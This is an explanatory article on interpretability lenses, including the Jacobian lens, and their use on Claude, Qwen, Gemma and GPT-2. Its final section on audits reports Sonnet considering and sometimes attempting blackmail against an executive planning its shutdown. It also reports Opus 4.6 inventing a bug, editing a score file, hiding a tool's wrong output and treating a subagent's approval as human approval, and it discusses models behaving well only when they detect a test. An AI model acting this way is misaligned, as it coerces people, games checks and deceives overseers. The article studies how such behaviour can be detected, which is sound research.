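The distribution of the hidden states also matters. By Stein's lemma, if a function's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, its average derivative equals the slope of the best linear regression. If the hidden states were Gaussian, some would lie right at the threshold of the switch, where a tiny change has a huge effect, and these would make up the whole difference. An earlier analysis used the lemma to treat the Jacobian lens as an approximate regression. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, since a few of their coordinates take extreme values. If so, the lemma doesn't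 prove that the Jacobian lens and regression agree, but experiments would have to measure how much they differ on a real model.

### Recovering intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Sonnet 4.5 using six sets of prompts: multi-step facts, associations, multilingual questions, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. For each prompt, they knew beforehand which intermediate concept the model should compute, and they looked for it at one chosen position. Each concept was a single token.

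A lens recovered a concept at k if it ranked the concept among the top k tokens at any layer. The researchers combined the results for different values of k into one score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the concept first. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its scores were modestly higher than the logit lens's on multi-step facts and associations, and much higher on the other four sets. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

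Correcting for drift seems to explain little of this lead. Nanda points out that a version of the Jacobian lens counting only effects on the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the gain came from counting effects on later tokens. A concept such as basketball may be useful several words before the model has any reason to write "basketball", and a lens based only on the next token is likely to miss it.

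The score may also understate what the present-only version can do. A method gets full credit for finding a concept at any layer, and concepts often remain in the late layers, where the logit lens works well. Gurnee and colleagues told Nanda that even the present-only version reads earlier layers better than the logit lens does.

The results didn't depend much on other details of the fitting method, such as using medians instead of means. A Jacobian lens fitted on ten passages beat both other lenses, and using 1,000 passages improved the scores only modestly. Changing the kind of text brought no meaningful gain, although the language of the text can change the top token, as we saw earlier with lenses fitted on English and Chinese.

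To test whether the directions affect the model's output, the researchers removed each concept's direction from the hidden states, using the direction given by each lens in turn. On multi-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's, measured by KL divergence.

The order reverses for next-token prediction, where the tuned lens did best and the Jacobian lens did worst, even though the Jacobian lens's directions affected the model most. Someone who compared the three lenses only on next-token prediction would have discarded the Jacobian lens.

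### Swapping one concept for another

Removing a direction shows that it matters, but a swap makes a more specific prediction. The lens direction for a token is its row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues put their directions into a matrix V as columns, calculate how much of each the state contains, and exchange the two amounts:

c = V⁺ h

h_new = h + V (c_swapped − c)

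V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V. In the toy model, with J as the identity, the directions for Paris and Rome are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The state (1.2, 0.4) is 0.6 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. Swapping these two coefficients gives (0.4, 1.2), and the model predicts Rome. In a real model, with thousands of coordinates, the swap doesn't change the part of the state at right angles to both directions.

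On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" in Sonnet's activations changed its answer from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, "fight" appeared in the readout before Sonnet had written the second line, which ended in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. On 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping the intermediate concept produced the right new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In all three models, swaps worked better with the Jacobian lens's directions than with those of the other two lenses.

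In Sonnet, swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, "8", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the concept swaps don't work just because the two directions overlap. If they did, swapping the animal would also swap part of the answer, and both kinds of swap should work at the same layers.

In another experiment, the researchers found concept directions without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each direction into a part they could reproduce by combining 25 of the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of answers on 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, and this fell to 6% when they kept the first part from changing in later layers. This is the best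 evidence that the lens finds directions that Claude reasons with, since the concept directions came from another method.

The swaps work better for some concepts than for others. The researchers tested swaps such as France for China on several questions, including the country's capital, language and continent. Swapping countries gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 attempts, while swapping number words never did in 48 attempts, although the expected answer sometimes moved up the ranking. Concepts that were only weakly present in the readout beforehand were the hardest to swap. The number swaps may have failed because Claude works with small numbers in some other way, or because its representation of "four" doesn't match the lens's direction for that token.

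The lens also leaves out information that the model uses routinely. When Sonnet continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

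### Where in Claude the lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues give layers as percentages of the model's depth. The three lenses agree only near the end.

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | What the lenses return |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | Mostly noise; no two lenses agree |
| 38–58% | The Jacobian lens starts to show intermediate concepts, and the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| 62–92% | The logit lens increasingly agrees with the Jacobian lens; the tuned lens shows the coming output |
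| Last few layers | All three show the next token |

In the second band, the Jacobian lens's and the logit lens's directions for the same token become similar well before the readouts do. The cosine similarity between the directions rises from near zero to about 0.7, but the two lenses still seldom have the same top token. The remaining difference between the directions is evidently large enough to change which token ranks first.

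In the first third of Claude's layers, the Jacobian lens's directions occupy only a small part of the available space. Either these layers contain little that Claude could put into words, or they contain more, but in a form that an average Jacobian can't detect so many layers before the output.

An experiment with ambiguous inputs suggests a real change at the end of this stretch. The researchers replaced the input vector of a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state shifted gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it was close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. They measured this without the lens, so the lens alone can't explain the boundary. But the experiment can't show whether the earlier layers hold concepts that the lens misses.

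### Qwen and Gemma

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages. They left out each passage's first four tokens, whose hidden states have unusually large norms. They had to rewrite the six prompt sets because the model must be able to answer the questions without written reasoning.

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens in Sonnet 4.5 | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
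|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | Modest | Swaps had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Associations | Modest | Low scores, though related words ranked high |
| Multilingual | Large | Replicated |
| Order of operations | Large | Failed |
| Poetry | Large | Failed |
| Typos | Large | Replicated |

Nanda counts associations as a success because the new prompts had only one listed answer where several would have been reasonable. He concludes that the core claims hold for Qwen. On a stricter count, two of the six sets replicated clearly. Nanda suspects the two failures came from mistakes in the experiment or from Qwen being weaker than Claude.

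The result on multi-step facts fits the theory least well. If swapping the answer always works better than swapping the intermediate concept, the model may not be taking two steps. It might combine a general direction for French things with a direction for capital cities to get Paris. Swapping France for another country would then work because it also changes one of the directions that produce the answer. Nanda's explanation is that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. In Claude, swapping intermediate concepts took effect earlier, which is hard to explain with a single shared direction.

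Even so, Nanda recommends the lens mainly for suggesting hypotheses. An average Jacobian gives noisy directions, so the lens will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The noise probably matters more for interventions than for reading, because steering along a faulty direction adds the error to the model's activations.

*JLence* independently implements the Jacobian lens for four smaller models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In one test, the models had to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until layer 31. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, "France" was first as early as layer 6.

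This is a single prompt, and "Paris" is its answer, so the comparison mostly tests whether a lens can predict the model's output. An early "Paris" might even be a forecast, which is a problem the tuned lens has. The early "France" is more informative because it is the intermediate step.

Swapping France for China in these models changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency together, as it had in Claude. *JLence* also applied the swap to a question about Germany, whose answer should not have changed. The answer stayed the same in Qwen2.5 7B, which gave "Beijing" a probability of only about 0.005. Gemma 2 9B gave "Berlin" a probability of 0.58 before the swap and "Beijing" 0.72 after it, so the swap had in effect replaced European countries in general.

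Removing the lens's directions had similarly unspecific effects in smaller models, but not in Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each position in Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero at the strongest setting, but it could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 directions lowered performance on multi-step questions by 35.6%, but removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%. *JLence* used fixed directions for this test instead of choosing them for each input, so the methods differ. However, tests on the Qwen models that chose directions for each input also found no selective effect. The evidence that these directions matter specifically for reasoning therefore comes from much larger models.

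### The negative result on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium, and the two virtually tied at the remaining layer. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 50.

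A programming error is an unlikely explanation. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced J, and its derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes. The first version of the lens used only 30 sequences, but refitting it on 150 made almost no difference. Ten passages were enough for Claude, but 150 may not be enough for GPT-2.

Skipping the first 32 tokens of each sequence helped much more. The Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers improved from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far behind the logit lens. Removing the bonus that GPT-2's final bias gives to frequent words made both lenses worse and didn't change which one did better.

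On next-token prediction, this agrees with the results from Claude, where the Jacobian lens also did worst. The work of Ostrow and colleagues suggests that this is because averaging suppresses information that changes from one token to the next, which includes much of what determines the next word. On other models, the comparison depends on size. *JLence* found that in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens matched the model's top token at least as often as the Jacobian lens did in the middle layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the Jacobian lens led at layer 19, with 10.7% against 2.7%.

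A second measurement is more of a challenge because the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on the tokens one to five places further on, where averaging effects on later positions might be expected to help. In GPT-2 Small, its log-probabilities for these tokens were 8 to 9 units lower than the logit lens's, and even a gap of 8 means about 3,000 times less probability. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap was smaller, but it grew from 5.0 units one place on to 7.3 units five places on.

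For these models, the Jacobian lens predicts later text poorly. This doesn't directly contradict its use on Claude, because the lens shows what a state makes more likely on average across many texts, and a concept such as "spider" can determine an answer without the model writing the word. Most of the next five tokens are also ordinary words that depend on the text in between. But the result does rule out treating the readout as a list of words the model is about to use.

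The test included no swaps and no prompts with known intermediate concepts, so it doesn't show whether the Jacobian lens could find such concepts in GPT-2. The logit lens is also unusually hard to improve on here, because GPT-2's hidden states are readable from early on and leave little to correct. For a small model like this, the logit lens is the better default until someone runs the missing tests.

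### Concepts longer than one token

All the lenses so far can show a whole word only if it is a single token. In one test, Sonnet read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so the Jacobian lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext", the second presumably from "extortion". On a question whose unstated intermediate step was photosynthesis, the closest token it could show was "phot". A reader who already suspects the answer can complete these fragments, but "black" could begin many other words.

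The model's vocabulary also limits which concepts a lens can show. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including several that mean roughly "what does this mean". Nanda and colleagues noticed these tokens in readouts of ambiguous sentences, such as lines of poetry and crossword clues. Steering away from them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The team calls the finding preliminary because they chose the prompts by hand and removing the tokens' directions had little effect. The lens might be unable to show the same thing in a model with an English-based vocabulary.

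The Jacobian can't easily be extended to longer words, because the probability of a word's second token depends on the model having already written the first. Gurnee and colleagues propose the template lens instead. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would appear. They then averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages and calculated a direction for the word:

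t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state before the word w, and μ is the average over all the passages. Σ is the covariance matrix of these states. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the influence of coordinates that vary a lot regardless of the word, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.

The template lens showed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. It also made new swaps possible. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Sonnet answered "Russian", and swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the answer to "German". Swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" didn't work. On 126 multi-step prompts, the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer intermediate concepts, while the template lens did about equally well on concepts of one to four tokens.

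A template is a kind of regression. It records what hidden states look like before a given word, not what a small change to them would do. Stein's lemma implies that it would approximate the Jacobian lens if hidden states were Gaussian. In practice, like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers where the intermediate concept should be. Some words also appear near the top of its lists regardless of the text, so the researchers delete them from its vocabulary. Adding a new word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

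Even with longer words, the readout is an unordered list, so a reader can't tell from "spider", "legs" and "eight" what has eight of what. Another method, the oracle lens, trains one model to propose short phrases for a hidden state and another to turn each phrase into a direction. On the emails, it returned "expose his affair and", which at least connects an action to its object. However, it requires fine-tuning two extra models, and its phrases account for only 31% of the variance in the hidden states, even after rescaling.

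## Does a readout show which language a model thinks in?

When Llama 2 translates a French word into Chinese, the logit lens often shows the English word partway through the network. Many people have concluded from results like this that language models think in English and translate at the end. If models do think in English, they might also carry English assumptions into answers in other languages.

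### Llama 2 between French and Chinese

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In the main task, each prompt gave four words with their translations, then a fifth word, such as the French "fleur", and an opening quotation mark where its Chinese translation should go. The correct next token in this example is 花, "flower".

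Many tokens belong to more than one language. "An", for example, is common in English, French and German. So Wendler and colleagues picked 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, which lets the lens give each word's probability directly. Many German, French and Russian words take several tokens, so for those they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. They dropped words that start with the same token as their English translation. They also did not use the tuned lens, because training it to match the final Chinese output would remove any English from the readouts of earlier layers.

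In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply. The Chinese word grew slowly and took over only near the end. The source word (in French, German or Russian) stayed at zero throughout. The same order appeared when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, with no translation requested. Mistral 7B behaved the same way.

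When the model only had to repeat a word, English still came first for German, French and Russian, but the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English is weaker when a language's words are single tokens, as all the chosen Chinese words were. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation well. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet in the repetition task Estonian behaved much like Chinese and overtook English in the middle layers.

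### English words or concepts close to English

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 hold concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens than to others because the model was trained on so much English. They don't conclude that the model translates its input into English and then works from the translation.

Their argument rests on how little of the hidden state the lens uses. They measured this with token energy, E:

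E(h)² = average of cos²(h, w_t) / average of cos²(w_s, w_t)

The average in the numerator is over all tokens t, and the one in the denominator is over all pairs of tokens s and t. A state with an energy of 1 is as close to the rows of W_U as the rows are to one another. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the energy was about 0.2 until layer 70 of 80, then rose to 0.3 just as the readout changed from English to Chinese. The low energy in the middle layers means that most of the state there points in directions that have little effect on token scores.

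This makes it unlikely that the state is just an English word that has yet to be translated. But it doesn't show what else the state contains, so "concept space" is an interpretation of the part that the lens can't decode.

### English in open-ended writing

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They had each of four models write 720 sentences from short openings, and checked whether the logit lens showed the English equivalent of each generated word. As Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns, but not English versions of "du" or "le". In Llama and Aya, grammatical words seldom appeared in English first.

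Words with the same spelling in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch, make this count ambiguous. The results for Mandarin avoid the problem.

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that appeared in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

Models trained on more languages showed less English. Schut and colleagues suggest that size may also matter, since smaller models have less room for separate representations. But Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and showed the least English of all. Even in Aya, whose main training languages included Chinese, the English word appeared for two in five words.

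The two teams disagree partly because they studied different tasks. Wendler and colleagues asked for one correct token, whereas Schut and colleagues let the models choose among many continuations. Schut and colleagues also point out that a model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes.

### How a state with no language can read as English

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda raises a doubt that applies to all of these readouts. The rows of W_U for a word and its translation probably point in similar directions and differ mainly by a vector for the language. Any state that contains the concept will then give both words high scores, and a small bias can determine which ranks first.

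A toy example with two coordinates shows several such biases. The first coordinate stands for the concept of a flower, and the second for language, with negative values for English and positive values for Chinese. In every row of the table, the hidden state is (1, 0), so it represents the concept but neither language.

| Source of the bias | Row for "flower" | Row for 花 | Vector that W_U receives | flower | 花 |
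|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Longer English row | (2, −2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| English row closer to the concept | (1.4, −0.2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Lens fitted on English text | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Lens fitted on Chinese text | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Nanda suggests that the English row is longer, while Wendler and colleagues' own explanation is that it is closer to the concept. In Llama 2 70B, the rows have an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, or about 15%. Making a row 15% longer would raise a logit of 20 to 23, which multiplies the token's odds by about 20. But these figures cover the whole vocabulary, so they don't show whether English rows are longer than Chinese ones.

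A shared direction can't fully explain the Llama 2 result, because it should also have raised the probability of the French word, which stayed at zero. Either the hidden state or W_U favours English in particular, and the lens can't show which. Nanda still thinks that, on balance, Claude represents things in English by default, and suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

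### Changing only the fitting text

The last two lines of the table concern fitted lenses, and a Jacobian lens is an average over the texts used to fit it. Strengthening the concept of a flower will mostly make Chinese words more likely in a Chinese text and English words more likely in an English one. The average can therefore reflect the language of the fitting texts even if the hidden state being read isn't specific to any language.

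The experiment by He and colleagues described earlier tests this directly by changing only the text used to fit the lens. They fitted each lens on 100 web texts in one language and read the hidden states at the end of 80 prompts. They tested Qwen3.5-9B as well as Ministral-3-8B. For Qwen, they added German lenses and a ridge lens, which is a regression related to the tuned lens. The table shows how often two lenses gave different top tokens at the earliest and latest layers tested, which were 22 and 31 for Ministral and 21 and 29 for Qwen.

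| Model | Lenses compared | Earliest layer | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | English and Chinese Jacobian, two pairs | 100% | 64–65% |
| Ministral | Two English Jacobian | 8% | 4% |
| Ministral | Two Chinese Jacobian | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese Jacobian | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen | English and German Jacobian | 80% | 29% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese ridge | 91% | 24% |
| Qwen | English Jacobian and English ridge | 92% | 49% |

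With more text (300 texts per lens), the English and German lenses disagreed even more often at layer 21, on 87% of prompts. He and colleagues left out words that look alike in English and German, so the effect isn't limited to languages with different scripts.

The Ministral comparison is more convincing because it includes lenses fitted twice in the same language. The Qwen comparison lacks this control, so the disagreement there is harder to interpret. Two lenses fitted on English can also disagree on 92% of prompts if they use different methods (last line of the table).

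Two lenses can give different top tokens in the same language, so He and colleagues also checked the script. For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This split was less common with 300 texts. It didn't occur for digits and proper names whose expected token is the same in both languages.

### Shared features beneath different tokens

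To find out whether the differing tokens have anything in common, He and colleagues used the sparse autoencoder they had trained on the rows of W_U. It approximates each row as an average row μ plus a few learned directions, or features:

w_t ≈ μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Multiplying this by the vector x that the lens passes to W_U splits a token's logit into parts:

x · w_t = x · μ + z₁(x · d₁) + z₂(x · d₂) + … + remainder

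The dominant feature is the one that contributes most to the logit, whether positively or negatively. In the toy example, the row for "flower" is the concept direction (1, 0) plus an English direction (0, −1), and the row for 花 is the same concept direction plus a Chinese direction (0, 1). The English lens gives "flower" a logit of 1.5, with 1 from the concept and 0.5 from the language. The Chinese lens gives 花 the same logit, with the same split. The two lenses have different top tokens, but most of the logit comes from the concept in both cases.

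In the earlier prompt about the capital of the UK, for example, the same feature dominated the scores of "London" and its Chinese name. When the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens, the dominant feature was the same in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral.

The similarity extends beyond the dominant feature. He et al. compared the full lists of contributions behind the two top tokens and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 between the English and Chinese lenses. For different concepts within the same kind of task, it was below 0.10. This rules out the explanation that the lenses disagree because each returns some common word of its own language whatever the prompt. Two Ministral lenses fitted in the same language reached 0.98 to 0.99, so the fitting text still affects how much each feature contributes.

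Retraining the autoencoder can spread one feature's tokens over several new features, so a match on a single feature depends partly on the particular autoencoder. The features also come from W_U, so they show what two token scores have in common, which may not be what the model computes with. He and colleagues removed feature directions to see how the scores changed, but they did this only at the final scoring step and did not let the model continue from the altered state.

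### The logit lens without any fitting

The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so this objection doesn't apply to the results on Llama 2 or to those of Schut and colleagues. It doesn't fully explain the English in Claude either. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test in which Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The Jacobian lens showed "big" in English before the Chinese answer, 大. In a comparison of the two lenses on a multilingual prompt, the plain logit lens also showed "big" or "large" before the answer.

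The biases in W_U remain, and they don't always favour English. He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-2B the English opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, "It was the best of times, it was". At the second "it", the logit lens's top token at layer 18 was 最差, Chinese for "worst", three words before "worst" appears in the novel. At other positions the lens gave unrelated Chinese tokens, including one that means "work needs", and a few tokens in Persian and Greek. On Ministral, the lens gave "worst" in English for the same opening. But for a sentence about a "simple network architecture", it gave the German fragment "einf", from "einfach" ("simple"), before it gave "straightforward".

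Qwen's readout on an English passage from Dickens includes the Chinese token 最差 ("worst"). This evidence comes from only a few prompts, but it shows that a token's meaning can fit the text when its language doesn't. English tokens in a readout therefore don't prove that a model thinks in English.

### Interventions across languages

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the Jacobian lens's directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" on the Chinese antonym prompt, and Claude's answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). They take this as a sign that Claude in some sense thinks in English here and separately keeps track of the language of the answer. The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readout.

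The swap is good evidence that Claude uses the concept. It is much weaker evidence that the concept is in English, as the arithmetic shows. If the state contains the amounts c_big and c_long of the two directions, swapping them adds

(c_big − c_long)(v_long − v_big)

Suppose that each direction is a concept plus the same English vector e, so that v_big = s_big + e and v_long = s_long + e. The English vector cancels, and the swap changes only the concept:

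(c_big − c_long)(s_long − s_big)

Swapping the Chinese words' directions would then push the state in the same way as swapping the English ones. If the Chinese swap failed where the English one worked, the evidence that the model thinks in English would be much stronger.

Schut and colleagues found content shared across languages without relying on readouts. They blended hidden states from "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation in different proportions. The models still named the right city about as often as before, and the blend mainly affected the language of the answer, which tended to be English. One would expect this if the hidden state is roughly the sum of a part representing the fact and a part representing the language.

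Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals, using vectors made from sentences in different languages. English vectors worked best, even better than vectors made in the language the model was writing in. They argue that vectors from every language would work equally well if concepts were fully independent of language.

This is the best evidence that English has a special role, because it depends on what the models write rather than on the language of a token in a list. But an English vector may just measure a shared concept more cleanly. A concept spread over several tokens is harder to capture in one vector, and the target words average fewer tokens in English, with 1.4 against 2.1 in Dutch for Llama 3.1 and 1.3 against 3.5 in Mandarin for Mixtral. A model that knows English better may also represent English sentences more consistently.

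*Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that, on maths problems, steering towards Spanish, German or French gave results comparable to steering towards English. The paper suggests that widely used languages in general may play the same role as English. However, the researchers chose these three partly because their representations in the model were already close to those of English.

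A readout can also name a language, but this is no more reliable a guide to the language a model writes in. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages, followed by different tasks. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question. Claude then identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence didn't show which answers depended on it.

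## Token lists as evidence of beliefs and intentions

If a model behaves well in a safety test only because it has noticed the test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Auditors usually look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

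Auditors have therefore started to look for words such as "fake" in readouts. But a word can appear in a readout whether or not the model's answer depends on it, as "Spanish" did in Claude's. A mistake here could lead auditors to wrongly accuse a model of deceit or wrongly clear it.

### Six audits of Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes six scenarios from Anthropic's audits in which the researchers applied the Jacobian lens to a transcript and interpreted the words they found.

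| Scenario | Words in the readout | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that would allow blackmail | "leverage", "threat", "survival"; also "fake", "fictional" | Ablation of "fake" and similar words |
| Opus 4.5 receives fabricated search results | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | Readout only |
| Opus 4.6 invents a software bug and reports it as found | "panic", "fake" | Readout only |
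| Opus 4.6 edits a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | Readout only |
| Opus 4.6 silently replaces a tool's wrong output | "hiding", "secret" | Readout only |
| Opus 4.6 has a subagent approve an action and treats this as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | Readout only |

In the blackmail scenario, the emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Just before Sonnet's reply, the readout included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as Sonnet considering coercion, and most people who read those emails would think of blackmail too. But Sonnet did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so these words were not a sign that it was about to.

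The evidence about "fake" is much better. The researchers compiled 28 tokens that suggest an artificial situation, including "fictional", "benchmark" and "mock", and removed the directions for those tokens from Sonnet's middle and later layers. The share of runs in which Sonnet wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs it still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

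This shows that recognising the test was one reason for Sonnet's good behaviour, though not the only one. The experiment compared ablation only with no ablation, so it can't rule out that removing 28 other directions would also have made Sonnet less careful. That is less likely, because remarks about testing nearly disappeared. An equivalent experiment for "leverage" would remove that direction in the runs that end in blackmail and check whether the attempts stop.

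The other five cases have no such test. Opus 4.5 left the fabricated search results out of its answer and reported invented research progress instead. The word "injection" suggests that it took the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it, but doesn't show that this was why it left them out. In the Opus 4.6 cases, the transcripts already show the misbehaviour. The readouts could help distinguish deceit from an honest mistake, but "hiding" in one of them could easily be misread as a confession. It appeared before the tool had returned its wrong output, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

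In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readout. Removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the model used them.

### From a high score to a belief

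If an auditor sees "fake" in a token list and concludes that the model believes it is being tested, the auditor is making several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The token scores highly | The readout |
| The model represents the concept | The word outranks comparable control words, and does so only when the concept should be present |
| The model uses the concept | Changing its direction changes behaviour as predicted, and changing other directions doesn't |
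| The model believes or intends it | The concept guides what the model does across different situations, and reading about it, denying it or imagining it can't explain the result |

Ni and Zou took the middle two steps but deliberately not the last. After other agents had talked a model out of a correct answer, the Jacobian lens still ranked the unspoken link behind that answer in its top 100 tokens more often than an unrelated entity. The difference in rates was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B, so these models still represented the link while giving the wrong answer.

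To test whether the models could still use it, Ni and Zou added the link's direction to the hidden state. This restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated entity's direction. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%. In Gemma it made no difference, although the link was about as readable there as in the larger Qwen model. (They chose the best steering strength after seeing the results, so the percentages are probably somewhat high.)

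These results don't show that the models privately kept their first answer. On average, the models also represented the premise behind the other agents' wrong answer, at 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 above the control. If representing a premise meant believing it, these models would tend to believe two incompatible premises. Ni and Zou therefore use "dissent" to mean a represented premise, not a belief.

### Reading, denying and imagining

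Telling a model not to think about something can also make it appear in the readout. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a text, a target concept practically never appeared. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when they added an instruction to think about the concept, and less often, but still sometimes, when they told Claude to ignore it. The concept appeared more often with "don't think about" than with "ignore", and merely mentioning it could make it appear almost as often as asking Claude to focus on it. So "blackmail" might be prominent in the readout whether a model is planning blackmail, is ruling it out, or has instructions that forbid it.

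"Fictional" is on the list of words that suggest Claude has recognised a test, but it also appears in Claude's readout when Claude plays a character other than itself. An auditor who searched ordinary role-play for that word would find many apparent signs that Claude suspected a test.

Several alarming words in one readout are not much stronger evidence than one. After Sonnet read the word "shark" in a list, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean", hardly any of which were in the list. "Fake", "fraud" and "poison" may likewise all come from a single impression and its associations.

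A readout can also lack a word for something that affects the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. It appeared only when they asked for the part of speech. Similarly, a model could respond to signs of a test without any word for testing appearing in its readout. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the representations that the lens can read.

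Nanda recommends the lens mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and he would like to use it in audits of Google's Gemini models. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he predicts many false positives, some because people will misread the results, and says he wouldn't be surprised if the lens didn't help in a given investigation. He adds that almost no existing interpretability technique is reliable enough to flag everything important.

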